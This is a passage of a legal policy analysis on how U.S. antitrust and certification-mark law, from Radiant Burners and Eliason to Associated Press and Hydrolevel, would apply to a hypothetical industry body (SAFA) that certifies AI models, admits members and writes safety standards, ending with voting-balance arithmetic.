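Radiant Burners, a small company in Lombard, Illinois, made a ceramic gas burner for heating houses. It twice submitted the burner to the American Gas Association, which tested gas equipment and put a seal of approval on whatever passed. The Association did not approve it either time. Radiant Burners sued the Association and ten of its members: two gas utilities, two pipeline companies and six manufacturers of gas burners.

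According to the Seventh Circuit's *Radiant Burners Inc v. Peoples Gas Light and Coke Company* (1959), the plaintiff alleged that competing manufacturers and the utilities sat on the committee that decided which burners to approve, and that the tests followed no objective standard. The plaintiff also alleged that the utilities refused to supply gas for burners without the seal, and that the defendants had persuaded towns to require the seal by law.

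The appeals court found no boycott, because the Association had agreed to test the burner and only declined to approve it, and Radiant Burners did not buy from or sell to any of the defendants. The court also found no sign that the public was buying fewer gas burners as a result, so it upheld the dismissal of the suit.

The American Gas Association (1960) told the Supreme Court that it withheld its seal because its standard required metal in a part that Radiant Burners made of ceramic. This was a design standard, so a ceramic burner would fail however safe it was. The Association argued that the market should decide whether ceramic was just as good. This argument was weaker because buyers of the ceramic burner could not get gas for it.

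In *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co.* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court revived Radiant Burners's suit. The Court thought it obvious that nobody would buy a gas burner, however good, without gas to burn in it. It treated a conspiracy to withhold the gas as unlawful by its nature, so Radiant Burners did not need to show any wider harm to the public. It also did not matter that the victim was a single manufacturer so small that its loss would make little difference to the economy.

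The short opinion decided only that the complaint was sufficient. No court had yet heard evidence on whether the tests were arbitrary or whether the utilities had acted together. The Association suggested an innocent explanation for at least one refusal, by a Milwaukee utility that was not a defendant. That utility had cited a city ordinance that allowed only approved burners or their equals.

### Eliason: a seal the plaintiff could have had

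In 1971 Eliason Corporation, which made walk-in coolers and freezers almost entirely for food stores, sued the National Sanitation Foundation. Public health specialists had founded the nonprofit in 1944, when thousands of local health codes contradicted one another and a manufacturer might have to build the same product differently for different cities. The Foundation gave manufacturers and health officials a place to write common standards, and its subsidiary tested equipment and issued a seal. Eliason claimed that the seal amounted to a boycott of every product without it.

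*Eliason Corp. v. National Sanitation Foundation*, a 1977 decision of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how the refrigerator standard was written. A committee of manufacturers and a committee of health officials worked on drafts together. A council of public health consultants, which included no manufacturers, then had to approve the result or send it back. The standard mostly described results, such as smooth surfaces and easy cleaning. Where it named a material, it accepted any other that was equally sanitary and durable, so a refrigerator made of a new material could have met the standard.

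Testing was open to any manufacturer for $350 a year, plus a one-time payment of $750 for companies that had not helped write the standard. The Foundation also accepted results from other qualified laboratories. Local governments made their own decisions about the seal. Los Angeles required equipment to meet the standard or an equivalent but did not require the seal, and neither did any state.

Eliason had applied for testing in 1962. It learned early on that its coolers needed design changes, withdrew the application and got its $1,250 back. The judge concluded that Eliason had rejected the Foundation, not the other way around. The company's owner objected on principle to any private testing that led to a seal.

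Eliason's cooler sales rose from about $563,000 in 1962 to $845,000 in 1970 without the seal. This is weaker evidence than it looks that a company could compete without the seal, because the refrigerator standard did not apply to food stores and only a few health agencies enforced it there.

The Sixth Circuit upheld the judgment against Eliason in *Eliason Corporation v. National Sanitation Foundation* (1980). The court accepted that growing demand for the Foundation's seal made products without it harder to sell, but held that this alone did not prove a violation. Its test required either discrimination or manifestly anticompetitive and unreasonable conduct, and Eliason had shown neither. Nearly all the manufacturers in the program had to change their designs, and there were good health reasons for requiring the rounded corners and ungalvanized steel that Eliason's coolers lacked.

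The court also refused to treat the testing program as a separate restraint. Many states could not test equipment properly themselves, so a common laboratory made it more likely that the standard would mean the same thing everywhere.

### What separates the two cases

The most important difference is what happened to a product without the seal. Radiant Burners alleged that the gas utilities behind the seal had agreed to withhold the gas its customers needed to run its burners. Eliason could still sell its coolers, and no defendant had told a customer to avoid them. If the utilities had kept supplying gas, Radiant Burners would have had a much weaker case, closer to that of the eye surgeons in *Schachar*, who remained free to operate.

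The cases also differed in who judged the products. The Sixth Circuit cited *Radiant Burners* in support of its rule against discrimination, and it stressed that manufacturers did not control the Foundation or its laboratory. The Foundation had taken substantial contributions from companies with an interest in its work, so industry money did not by itself make the program unlawful. Manufacturers could also help draft the standard, but they did not make the final decisions.

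The cases came out differently partly because they were decided at different stages. The Supreme Court had to assume that everything Radiant Burners alleged was true, whereas Eliason lost after four years of gathering evidence. Radiant Burners might still have lost at trial, and a well-written complaint against the Foundation might have survived a motion to dismiss in 1961.

*Eliason* leaves some room for a plaintiff whose product was treated the same as everyone else's. In a footnote, the Sixth Circuit acknowledged that a standard might be so unreasonable in content that it harms competition overall, even if it also promotes uniformity. An open-weight developer could rely on that footnote if SAFA offered a seal to all models on equal terms but required a recall procedure that is possible only for closed models.

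### Trademark rules for certifiers

A seal can also be a *certification mark*, a type of trademark that shows buyers that a product meets somebody's standard. An LG dishwasher may carry LG's trademark next to ENERGY STAR, the certification mark of the Environmental Protection Agency. The agency certifies the dishwasher but does not make or sell it, as the USPTO's *Certification mark applications* explains.

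The owner of a registered certification mark has to follow rules that do not apply to ordinary trademarks. Under the U.S. Code's *Cancellation of registration*, at 15 U.S.C. 1064(5), anyone who expects the registration to harm them can ask to have it canceled, at any time, if the owner does one of the following:

- fails to control how others use the mark
- makes or sells any of the goods or services that carry it
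- lets others use it for purposes other than certification
- discriminates by refusing to certify someone who meets the standard

The FTC can also apply for cancellation on these grounds. The owner may advertise its certification program as long as it does not sell the certified products.

Meeting the duty of control would take some work in AI. If SAFA certified an open-weight model, people could strip out the safeguards and post the altered copy with the seal still on it. SAFA could limit each seal to one exact version, identified by a digital fingerprint of its files. A closed model would need the same treatment, since its developer might update it a week after the test.

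SAFA would not have to catch every misuse. In a 2012 case, an American company asked the Trademark Trial and Appeal Board to cancel the SWISS and SWISS MADE marks of the Federation of the Swiss Watch Industry. The Federation monitored the press, bought sample watches and inspected others that customs officers had seized. According to The TTABlog's *Precedential No. 3* (2012), the Board found these efforts reasonable and therefore sufficient, even though some misuse continued.

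The watch company also argued that the Federation discriminated, because its standard required final assembly and inspection in Switzerland for no good reason. The Board considered only whether the Federation let everyone who met the standard use the mark, not whether the standard was right. The company had no evidence that the Federation had turned away a qualifying watch.

The owner of a certification mark can exclude a competitor by changing the standard and then applying the new version to everyone. *The Unregulated Certification Mark(et)* (Fromer 2017) describes how Swiss rules raised the required Swiss share of a watch movement's value from 50 to 60 percent. Some large watchmakers had wanted 80 percent. They said they were protecting buyers, but smaller Swiss companies that relied on cheap foreign parts suspected them of trying to weaken competitors.

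Trademark law would not settle that argument, and its remedies are limited. Cancellation takes away the benefits of registration but does not compensate the excluded company, so a developer that wanted damages for lost sales would need an antitrust claim.

### When certified companies control the certifier

The owner of a certification mark may not sell the goods it certifies, so Google could not own a mark and put it on its own Gemini models. SAFA probably could own one, even if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic controlled SAFA, because the ban does not mention the owner's members.

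The Swiss Federation is itself a membership trade association. Heavner (2013) notes in *Running Like Clockwork* that the ban was not an issue in the watch case because the Federation did not make watches. Heavner expected the ban to matter little in practice, since most certifiers are trade organizations or testing laboratories. A challenger could argue that SAFA was just its founders under another name, but that argument would be difficult to make if SAFA had its own staff and outside directors.

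This leaves a gap in the law. Congress kept sellers from certifying their own goods because a seller may be tempted to deny certification to its competitors, and companies that jointly run a certifier have the same temptation. Section 1 of the Sherman Act can fill part of the gap because it covers agreements among those companies.

Even a certifier that sells no products of its own may favor its biggest customers. Fromer points out that these customers have more products to certify and pay higher fees, and that nonprofit certifiers also need revenue. A vague standard makes this favoritism easy to hide. The clearest evidence comes from the American film rating system run by the MPAA, the major studios' trade association. Fromer cites a study by Waguespack and Sorenson that compared MPAA ratings with those of an independent website. For films that were neither very mild nor very explicit, major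 studios were 24.2 percent less likely than independent producers to get a restrictive R rating. After the researchers adjusted for the independents' preference for controversial material, the gap was 7.1 percent.

The remaining gap does not prove favoritism, because a large studio may be better at arguing its case to the raters. An AI startup could face the same disadvantage if SAFA judged models by written safety cases.

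Fromer would require certifiers to publish their standards, give reasons for their decisions, submit to random audits and let affected companies comment on proposed changes. SAFA could do all of this voluntarily. It would then have records to show a court if a developer accused it of discrimination.

### AI certificates that companies can already get

Anthropic obtained certification to ISO/IEC 42001 in January 2025. This certification poses little antitrust risk, because the certifiers do not sell AI models and a company that has a dispute with one of them can hire another. A greater danger is that buyers will misunderstand the certificate. It covers how a company manages its AI work, but a hospital might take it to mean that a particular model is safe. Fromer argues that mistakes like this can hurt competition as well as customers, because buyers may pass over a product that has the quality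 they want.

In 2025, the startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company introduced AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. The standard covers risks such as security failures and unreliable answers. Outside auditors check an agent against the standard, and the company arranges insurance for agents that pass.

The company does not sell the agents it certifies, so the trademark ban would not stop it from owning a mark. An insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes also has a good reason to reject bad agents, although that reason is weaker if somebody else bears the loss. If most insurers agreed to cover only agents with the AIUC-1 certificate, the developer of an uncertified agent would be in much the same position as Radiant Burners.

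### Who certifies the auditors

SAFA plans to set qualifications for the independent auditors who test models, so its first seal might go to them. It could register a certification mark for their services, but it could not then sell audits under that mark. If SAFA also decides to run safety tests, it would be wise to keep them separate from anything it certifies.

SAFA's founders will be the auditors' most important customers, not their competitors. They might prefer auditors who ask few questions, and could write the qualifications to favor such auditors. Suppose SAFA turned down a small auditing firm that met its published criteria and had embarrassed one of the founders. The firm could ask for the mark to be cancelled. If the three founders had also agreed to hire only auditors with SAFA's approval, the firm could sue under Section 1 as well, and *Radiant Burners* would support its claim.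 European authorities condemned a somewhat similar rule that barred certified Dutch crane companies from hiring cranes from uncertified ones.

Congress may take this job away from SAFA. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have CAISI, the government's AI testing center, license *independent verification organizations*. Every frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire one, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The organization would check whether the developer's safety framework was adequate and whether the developer followed it, and would report its audits to CAISI.

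A government license would make it harder for the developers to decide among themselves who may audit them. Each developer would still choose and pay its own auditor, but CAISI would see all the reports and might notice if an auditor never found anything wrong. The sponsors published the draft bill for comment in June 2026 without saying when they would introduce it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

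California's SB 813 would have made certification voluntary and rewarded it with some protection from lawsuits. It did not pass the legislature in 2025. In October of that year, Axios' *Bill spotlight* reported that Fathom, the nonprofit behind the idea, expected a revised version in 2026 and similar bills in other states. Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman predicted that certifiers for AI safety would appear whatever legislators did, but would work better if legislators set specific targets.

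Legal protection would give certified companies a competitive advantage. A startup without a certificate would face lawsuits that its certified competitors could partly avoid, and its customers might hesitate to share that risk. If there were several verification organizations, a startup rejected by one could apply to another. But the organizations might then compete for clients by being lenient, so a state would have to supervise them as well as license them.

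### The Coalition for Health AI

The Coalition for Health AI is a nonprofit group of hospitals, technology companies and others that writes guidance on medical AI. Its early members included the Mayo Clinic, Google and Microsoft. In late 2023, its leaders and two federal health officials proposed a national network of "assurance laboratories" to test medical AI tools. A hospital could then rely on a laboratory's report about a tool, such as a program that predicts which patients will develop sepsis.

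Some Republican members of Congress objected in 2024 that several of the organizations behind the plan developed AI themselves and might judge their smaller competitors. In October 2025 Jim O'Neill, then the deputy health secretary, criticized the Coalition as serving established companies and said it did not speak for the government. Brian Anderson, the Coalition's chief executive, replied that the Coalition was not a regulator and that many of its members were startups. In 2024 the Coalition had drafted rules that would require laboratories to disclose conflicts of interest with the developers whose tools they tested.

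The Coalition's answer is only partly convincing. Startups can belong to a group with little say in who runs its laboratories, and a hospital that discloses its own sepsis program still has a reason to find fault with somebody else's. The National Sanitation Foundation dealt with this problem more directly by keeping manufacturers off the council that approved its standards. The Coalition could similarly bar a laboratory from testing any tool that competes with one its owner sells.

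The critics did not show that a laboratory had treated anyone unfairly, and under *Eliason* a suspicion about who controls a certifier is not enough. Much would depend on whether hospitals could ignore the laboratories' reports. In September 2025 the Coalition and the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published joint guidance on using AI and planned to follow it with a voluntary certification for hospitals. If hospitals ever needed a laboratory's approval of their AI tools to keep their accreditation, a startup that failed the test would have almost no customers left.

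## Refusing membership in a standards body

A company does not have to belong to a standards body to use its standards. Eliason, for instance, could have had its coolers tested without being a member. Refusing a company membership is therefore different from failing its product. The body may exclude or expel a company even if everything the company sells meets the standard.

The harm from being refused membership depends on what members get that outsiders don't. Members of a body like SAFA might vote on the standards and see drafts early. A member that saw a draft in January could have a new safeguard ready when the standard came out in July, while an outsider would only be starting work. Members might also warn one another about new attacks on their models, and they could mention their membership to customers. The body could give outsiders some of these benefits without letting them vote,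 for example by publishing its drafts.

Most of the law comes from three Supreme Court cases about a news agency, a stock exchange and a stationery cooperative. None of them involved a technical standard.

### Associated Press: competitors at the door

In the early 1940s more than 1,200 newspapers belonged to the Associated Press (AP), a nonprofit cooperative that gathered news from around the world. Members also sent AP the everyday news from their own districts, and the by-laws barred them from supplying it to anyone else. A newspaper outside AP therefore could not buy AP's reports or its members' local news.

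The U.S. Supreme Court's *Associated Press v. United States* (1945) describes how a newspaper could join the Associated Press (AP). If the newspaper would not compete with any member, the directors could admit it without charge. If a competing member objected, the applicant needed a majority vote of the members and had to pay AP 10 percent of all the regular dues AP had collected from the applicant's competitors since October 1900. For a new morning paper in New York, this payment came to $1,432,142.73.

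AP had once given its members an absolute veto over local competitors' membership. After the Illinois Supreme Court ruled against that arrangement, AP reorganized in New York and gradually softened the veto, most recently in 1942 while the Justice Department was investigating.

The Court held that the softer rules were still unlawful. It decided the case without a trial because the by-laws restrained trade on their face, whatever their effects had been so far. AP argued that nobody needed its news, since other agencies sold news and some papers managed without AP. The Court replied that a newspaper without AP was probably at a disadvantage, and that requiring proof of "indispensability" would leave the Sherman Act with no practical effect. The newspapers bound by AP's restrictions had about 83 percent of the circulation of U.S. English-language dailies.

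Justice Owen Roberts objected in dissent that AP kept from outsiders only what its members had paid to produce together. He reasoned that if two publishers could lawfully share reports only with each other, many publishers could too. Frontier developers could make the same argument for sharing warnings of new attacks only among themselves, since they pay the researchers who discover the attacks. The majority was more concerned that AP's members had used their combined power to make joining hardest for the newspapers that would compete with them.

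The remedy was fairly mild and did not require AP to admit everyone. AP could still restrict membership as long as an applicant's competitors had no power over the conditions of its admission and the by-laws declared that AP would ignore the effect on competition when it considered applications. Justice William Douglas added that AP would raise quite different problems if it later froze its membership at a fixed size.

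A general vote of the members would not necessarily have solved the problem. Judge Learned Hand had explained in the lower court that only a few members would have a direct interest in keeping out a particular applicant, but the others would know that one of their own competitors might apply later. SAFA would face the same problem if its founders voted on each new developer. Courts still rely on *Associated Press*. In 2024 a federal court in Puerto Rico cited it in a soccer league's suit against a soccer federation.

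### Silver: lines cut without a reason

Harold Silver traded bonds and shares in Dallas. His two firms did not belong to the New York Stock Exchange, but they had private telephone lines to firms that did. The shares he dealt in had no central marketplace, so dealers found the best price by constantly calling one another. In February 1959 the Exchange told its members to disconnect Silver's lines. He telephoned, wrote and traveled to New York to ask why, but officials told him the Exchange did not disclose its reasons. He alleged that one firm soon stopped operating and the other shrank.

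In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Exchange had ordered its members to cut their wire connections to Silver, a nonmember broker. The Supreme Court majority considered this a group boycott that would ordinarily be illegal per se. But the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 required exchanges to police their members, so some conduct that antitrust law would otherwise forbid could be excused. The Court allowed this only where necessary to make the Act work, and found that nothing in the Act called for secrecy. The Exchange lost because it had refused Silver's requests for an explanation and a hearing, and the Court did not consider whether the Exchange had good reasons for cutting him off.

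SAFA would be in a weaker position than the Exchange, because no statute requires it to police anyone. As planned, it would also lack the federal supervision that FINRA has, which could matter in court. In a footnote, the Supreme Court noted that a federal agency could review disciplinary decisions by FINRA's predecessor, and left open whether antitrust law would apply to those decisions in the same way.

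### Northwest Wholesale Stationers: when expulsion is illegal per se

Northwest Wholesale Stationers bought office supplies for about 100 retailers. Outsiders could buy at the same prices, but members received a share of the profits each year as a rebate. In 1978 the members voted to expel Pacific Stationery without giving it notice, a reason or a hearing. Pacific believed they had punished it for selling wholesale as well as retail. Northwest said Pacific had failed to report a change of ownership. Pacific had received about $10,000 in rebates that year, a little over 0.1 percent of its annual sales.

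An appeals court, relying on *Silver*, held the expulsion illegal per se because Northwest had provided no procedural safeguards. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers, Inc v. Pacific Stationery and Printing Co* (1985). It held that courts should not presume that expulsion from such a cooperative harms competition unless the cooperative has market power or exclusive access to something essential for competing effectively. Pacific had shown neither, so the rule of reason applied. The trial judge had found no harm to competition under that rule, and the Court sent the case back for the appeals court to review this finding.

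The Court also held that the lack of a hearing could not decide the antitrust question, because whether an expulsion is illegal per se does not depend on whether the member had a hearing. The hearing had mattered in *Silver* because the Exchange needed the 1934 law to justify its conduct.

Expulsion from a powerful body is not necessarily illegal per se. The Court required market power or exclusive access for that rule to apply, but did not say that either would always be enough.

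For SAFA, the answer could differ by membership benefit. A developer can compete without a vote on a voluntary test, and probably without the membership logo unless customers start to insist on it. Warnings about attacks are more like AP's news, because no single company can discover every attack. If the leading developers agreed to share their warnings only within SAFA, a court might well find that SAFA had exclusive access to something essential. The claim would be weaker if outsiders could get much the same warnings from a government office or independent researchers.

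### Admission to the Frontier Model Forum and SAFA

SAFA has not settled its membership rules, as 李 reports, but the Frontier Model Forum already has criteria for the same kind of company. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page requires an applicant to do the following:

- show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale
- publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks
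- show that it reviews its models' safety throughout their life, that a review can delay or suspend deployment, and that it supports outside evaluations and research
- take part in the Forum's activities and help to fund its safety work for at least three years

The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model, for membership purposes, as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. The Forum chose this definition to include more than the current leaders. A developer eight months behind them could still qualify.

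None of these criteria depends on whether the applicant would compete with a member, which is a clear advantage over AP's rules. Still, "expertise" and "commitment" leave room for judgment, and the companies on the Forum's board may be the applicant's competitors. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists senior policy executives from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among the members' representatives. The membership page gives an email address for applicants but describes no appeal for companies the Forum rejects.

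Members of the Frontier Model Forum also share information about threats under their 2025 agreement, and the Forum published a progress update on it in February 2026. The more useful the shared information becomes, the more carefully the Forum will have to justify refusing membership.

### Four applicants

Suppose SAFA's members see drafts early and share warnings about attacks only with one another. SAFA turns down four applicants for membership.

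The first applicant is a company of Meta's size that has publicly opposed SAFA. SAFA could reasonably refuse a company that would not accept duties that bind every member, such as reporting incidents or keeping warnings confidential. Public criticism is a much weaker reason, because a company can dislike one safety proposal and still cooperate on others, as Meta's membership in the Frontier Model Forum shows. A court would be suspicious if the applicant met every published criterion, or if SAFA had excused a friendlier company from the same duties. The founders could argue that such a rich company can find attacks itself, which might limit its losses from exclusion. But a large competitor may be the most able to keep prices down, so customers could lose more from its exclusion than from a startup's.

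A small developer of open-weight models would have more trouble replacing what SAFA offers. SAFA might refuse such a developer because its models are far from the frontier, or because it cannot securely store descriptions of attacks that nobody can yet stop. Either reason would be convincing if SAFA applied it to closed developers too. An entrance fee would look bad if, like the sum AP demanded in New York, it had little to do with the cost of serving a new member. A rule excluding all open-weight developers would also look bad, particularly if SAFA could not explain why a developer that publishes its models' weights cannot keep a secret.

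Admitting a Chinese laboratory raises a real security problem. American export rules might forbid members from sharing some technical information with it, and members could reasonably fear that the Chinese government would obtain their confidential warnings. These concerns justify withholding secrets, but not refusing to show the laboratory a draft that contains none. The refusal would look worse if SAFA admitted other foreign companies that posed similar risks, or if the minutes of its meetings showed that members had discussed the laboratory's low prices at length. If the law actually forbade SAFA to deal with the laboratory, the refusal would hardly be SAFA's own choice.

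The last applicant, an independent testing firm, sells its services to developers instead of competing with them. SAFA could deny such firms a vote because they would otherwise help decide which tests developers have to buy. It could also limit membership to developers and consult testers separately. The founders have less reason to exclude a tester than a competitor, but this changes if a founder owns a testing business or SAFA starts selling tests.

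The tester could also end up in a position like Silver's, because testers need access to a model before its release, much as Silver needed a telephone line to other dealers. Any developer may refuse that access on its own, but an agreement among developers to let only SAFA members test would be as risky as an agreement to hire only approved auditors.

In all four cases, SAFA would be wise to give its reasons in writing when it makes the decision. *Northwest* does not require this, but reasons that first appear during a lawsuit are less believable.

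### Whether an open body would be too slow or too weak

SAFA's founders could reply that a body open to everyone would never agree on a demanding standard. A developer with poor safeguards has a reason to join, since it could vote against a test that its model would fail. The problem is worst if every member must agree. Suppose each member independently has a 95 percent chance of accepting a strict limit. The chance that all of them accept it is about 77 percent with five members, but only about 8 percent with 50. A majority vote would help, unless most of the newcomers wanted a weaker limit.

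This is a good argument for admission requirements, and *Associated Press* does not prohibit them. SAFA could require every member to run the agreed tests and publish the results, which might deter companies that want to join only to obstruct.

In his *Silver* dissent, Justice Potter Stewart thought the public interest might sometimes require swift discipline, and feared that a swindler could collect treble damages merely because the Exchange had skipped a hearing. The majority answered that the Exchange already gave hearings to its own members, whose misconduct was just as urgent to address, and that a hearing could be quick when necessary. SAFA could similarly cut off a member's access to attack warnings on the day it suspected a leak, then hear the member's side within a week.

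A small body is not necessarily strict. The stock exchanges were closed clubs, and the Supreme Court recounted that Congress passed the 1934 law partly because the exchanges had been unable and unwilling to curb serious abuses. A large membership also doesn't prove that a body is open. AP had 1,247 members in 1942, but its bondholders got extra votes that controlled the choice of directors, and 99 members owned more than half of the bonds.

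SAFA might get most of the advantages of a small group by limiting who votes but sharing the other benefits more widely. It could publish its drafts and send attack warnings to any developer able to keep the warnings secure. A company without a vote would then find it much harder to show that its exclusion had harmed competition.

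## Fair procedure in standard setting

Even a standards body that admits every applicant can harm a competitor if a few insiders control what it publishes. This happened in 1971 at the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a nonprofit that writes safety codes. The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982) describes how two volunteers used the society's name against a small company and explains why the society was liable.

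### The boiler letter

A heating boiler can explode if its water runs low, so ASME's code required an automatic device to cut off the fuel in time. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In the mid-1960s Hydrolevel began selling a different kind, with a short time delay. The delay prevented needless shutdowns when surging and bubbling made the water level seem to dip for a moment.

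In early 1971 Hydrolevel won an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas, from McDonnell & Miller. John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. James and some colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, an insurance executive. They decided to write to ASME to ask whether a device with a time delay met the code, and James and Hardin worded the letter to get a negative answer. Another McDonnell & Miller vice president signed it.

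As usual, the ASME employee who received the letter passed it to Hardin, who had helped to write the question. Because Hardin treated his reply as an "unofficial communication", he did not have to show it to the rest of the subcommittee. He wrote that with a time delay there would be no assurance that the water would stay above the danger point. This was wrong, since a manufacturer could place the device high enough to cut off the fuel in time despite the delay. The employee signed the reply without checking it and sent it on ASME stationery.

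McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code. Hydrolevel learned of the letter months later from a former customer and demanded a correction. In June 1972 ASME conceded that the code did not prohibit time delays, but it added a warning suggested by James, who by then chaired the subcommittee. Customers stayed wary. After the Wall Street Journal wrote about the affair in 1974, another ASME committee investigated, failed to discover James's part in the original letter, and commended him for being forthright. His role became public in 1975, when he testified before a Senate subcommittee.

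Hydrolevel sued a few months later. Before the trial, it sold everything it owned for salvage value, except the lawsuit. McDonnell & Miller settled for $725,000 and Hardin's employer for $75,000. ASME went to trial and lost, and the court entered a $7.5 million judgment against it. An appeals court upheld the finding of liability but considered the damages excessive and ordered them recalculated.

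### Why the society was liable

ASME argued that it should not have to pay for a scheme it had neither approved nor meant to benefit from. The Supreme Court ruled against it, six to three. Five of the six justices relied on *apparent authority*, the rule that an organization is responsible for what its representatives do with powers it seems, to outsiders, to have given them. Hardin's reply did so much damage because it seemed to come from ASME. If McDonnell & Miller had sent the same reply on its own stationery, customers would have seen a company criticizing a competitor's product.

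The majority also reasoned that wider liability would make such schemes less likely. If ASME were liable only for conduct it had approved, it would have an incentive to know as little as possible about its volunteers, though only ASME could supervise all of them. The lawsuit had already led ASME to begin publishing its written interpretations of the codes, and in a few cases the review before publication had turned up technical errors. The majority did not excuse ASME for being a nonprofit, since it earned fees, prestige and influence from its codes.

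Chief Justice Warren Burger agreed with the result only because the jury had found that ASME adopted its members' misconduct. Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting, pointed out that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone. One fraudulent answer had exposed it to a judgment that would destroy many such organizations, while the companies that benefited had settled for a total of $800,000. This objection is serious for a small nonprofit that depends on volunteers, but it would be less persuasive from a body with founders as wealthy as SAFA's.

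Suppose a hospital asks SAFA whether a startup's method of monitoring its model meets a SAFA standard. An engineer who works for one of the founders chairs the relevant working group and answers no from a SAFA email address. If the engineer wrote the answer to hurt the startup, SAFA could be liable even if nobody else at SAFA had read it. The Court expressly left open the case of an honest answer with reasonable safety grounds. SAFA could protect itself by forbidding members to answer questions about competitors' products and by having a second person check every answer.

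### Five safeguards

Federal policy lists five attributes of a fair process for writing standards. The definitions below follow the Office of Management and Budget's 2016 circular on standards.

| Attribute | What it requires | What it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Interested parties can take part on equal terms and see how the process works | Established companies finish a standard before a newcomer hears of it |
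| Balance | A broad range of parties has a meaningful role, and no single interest dominates the decisions | One group outvotes everyone else |
| Due process | The body publishes its procedures, announces meetings, allows time to study drafts, shares objections and resolves conflicts impartially | Insiders rush a change through or settle a question in private, as Hardin did |
| Appeal | Somebody impartial hears complaints about procedure | The people who broke the rules judge the complaint |
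| Consensus | General agreement, though not necessarily unanimity, after fair consideration of objections | A majority ignores a good objection, or one member blocks everything |

The appeal covers only procedure. A developer could appeal on the ground that SAFA gave it two days to study a 200-page draft, but this definition would not entitle it to appeal merely because it thought the danger threshold was too low.

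Balance is the oldest of the five and the hardest to define. *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* (Baron, Contreras and Larouche, 2021) traces it to an international association for testing materials, founded in 1898, which wanted its committees split almost equally between producers and consumers. The association could not make anyone follow its standards, so it needed both sides to accept them.

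### From the 1998 circular to ANSI's current rules

Federal policy on these safeguards has changed more than once. The government's 1980 circular required standards bodies in which federal agencies took part to follow a list of procedures. The Reagan administration deleted the list in 1982, calling it burdensome and costly. The Justice Department supported the deletion but urged federal participants to keep standards proceedings open as a check on anticompetitive conduct.

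The 1998 version, published in the Federal Register (1998), listed all five attributes but defined only consensus. It required a standards body to consider all comments fairly, tell each objector what it had decided and why, and let members change their votes after reading the comments. The 2016 version defines all five attributes, but its shorter definition of consensus still calls for fair consideration of objections and no longer spells out the duty to give each objector reasons or the chance to change votes. A startup whose objection got no answer would therefore find the older text more useful. That text still matters because the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 refers to it by date.

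The 2016 definitions were a compromise. The Office of Management and Budget had first proposed that people be able to participate "at all stages" and have "full access" to one another's views. It dropped both phrases after commenters complained about the burden. Commenters also persuaded it to say explicitly that no single interest should dominate.

Both circulars guide federal agencies and do not govern how private bodies run themselves. The 1998 version expressed no preference between consensus standards and other privately written standards. Under the 2016 version, agencies should consider how far a standards body has the five attributes, and whether fees or other barriers keep out small companies and public interest groups. They can still use a standard from a body without those attributes, for instance if no suitable consensus standard exists. If SAFA were closed, an agency could therefore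 still adopt its standards, but the agency would be harder to persuade.

ANSI, which accredits American standards bodies such as INCITS, sets more specific rules for them in its *Essential Requirements*. ANSI (2026) confirmed in February that the 2025 edition remained in effect unchanged.

Under ANSI's traditional test of balance, no interest category should have more than a third of the members of a group voting on a safety standard, or a majority in a group voting on any other standard. ANSI suggests three categories (producers, users and people with a general interest) and allows others, such as insurers or testing laboratories. As Baron and colleagues explain, a group can exceed these limits, but it generally has to look for members from underrepresented categories, through advertisements or phone calls for example, and ANSI may ask for evidence that it tried. ULSE, the organization that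 writes UL's standards, allows a category up to half of the votes but aims for a third, according to its *ANSI Accredited Procedures* (2025).

ANSI has a separate rule against dominance, which applies to a single person or company as well as to an interest category. The rule covers dominance through superior "leverage" and "strength" as well as numbers. For example, a developer could dominate an AI committee with perfectly balanced membership if it wrote every draft and owned the only computers that could run the test.

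### A vote with and without limits

Suppose a standards body has 30 voting members and adopts a standard if at least 70 percent of them, or 21, vote for it. Frontier developers with closed models hold 21 votes. Open-weight developers, customers, and independent researchers hold three each. The frontier developers propose a standard requiring every developer to be able to recall a model after release. All 21 of them vote yes and the other nine members vote no. The standard passes, and the body announces "consensus" even though three of the four groups opposed it.

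A limit on each category's share changes the arithmetic:

| | No limit | Limit of one half | Limit of one third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes of the frontier developers | 21 | 15 | 10 |
| Votes they need from others | 0 | 6 | 11 |
| Can they block a standard alone? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under the one-third limit, no other category can have more than ten votes either, so the frontier developers have to convince members of at least two other categories. They would probably have to explain why a recall is necessary and whether some other precaution would work.

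But the ten frontier developers can still block any proposal if they all vote against it. For example, a proposal for mandatory outside audits that only customers and researchers support gets at most 20 votes and fails. Lowering the threshold to two thirds would end this veto, because 20 votes would then be enough, but it would also let any two categories overrule the third if all their members voted together.

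Attendance also matters if the body counts 70 percent of the votes cast instead of 70 percent of all members. If only half of the 20 other members vote, the threshold falls to 14 votes and the frontier developers need just four from outside their group. This could easily happen, because a company can pay an engineer to attend every meeting while a patients' group may have nobody to send. The body could require a minimum turnout from each category. It would also need a rule against recruiting new members just to win a vote, as the steel conduit makers did in *Allied Tube*.

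Balance also depends on how the body defines the categories. If it used ANSI's three suggested categories, closed and open-weight developers would both be producers, and the closed developers could take all ten of the producers' seats. Google could also try to vote a second time as a cloud provider. A sensible rule would classify members by their financial interests and count companies under common ownership as one member.

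### Disagreement over what balance means

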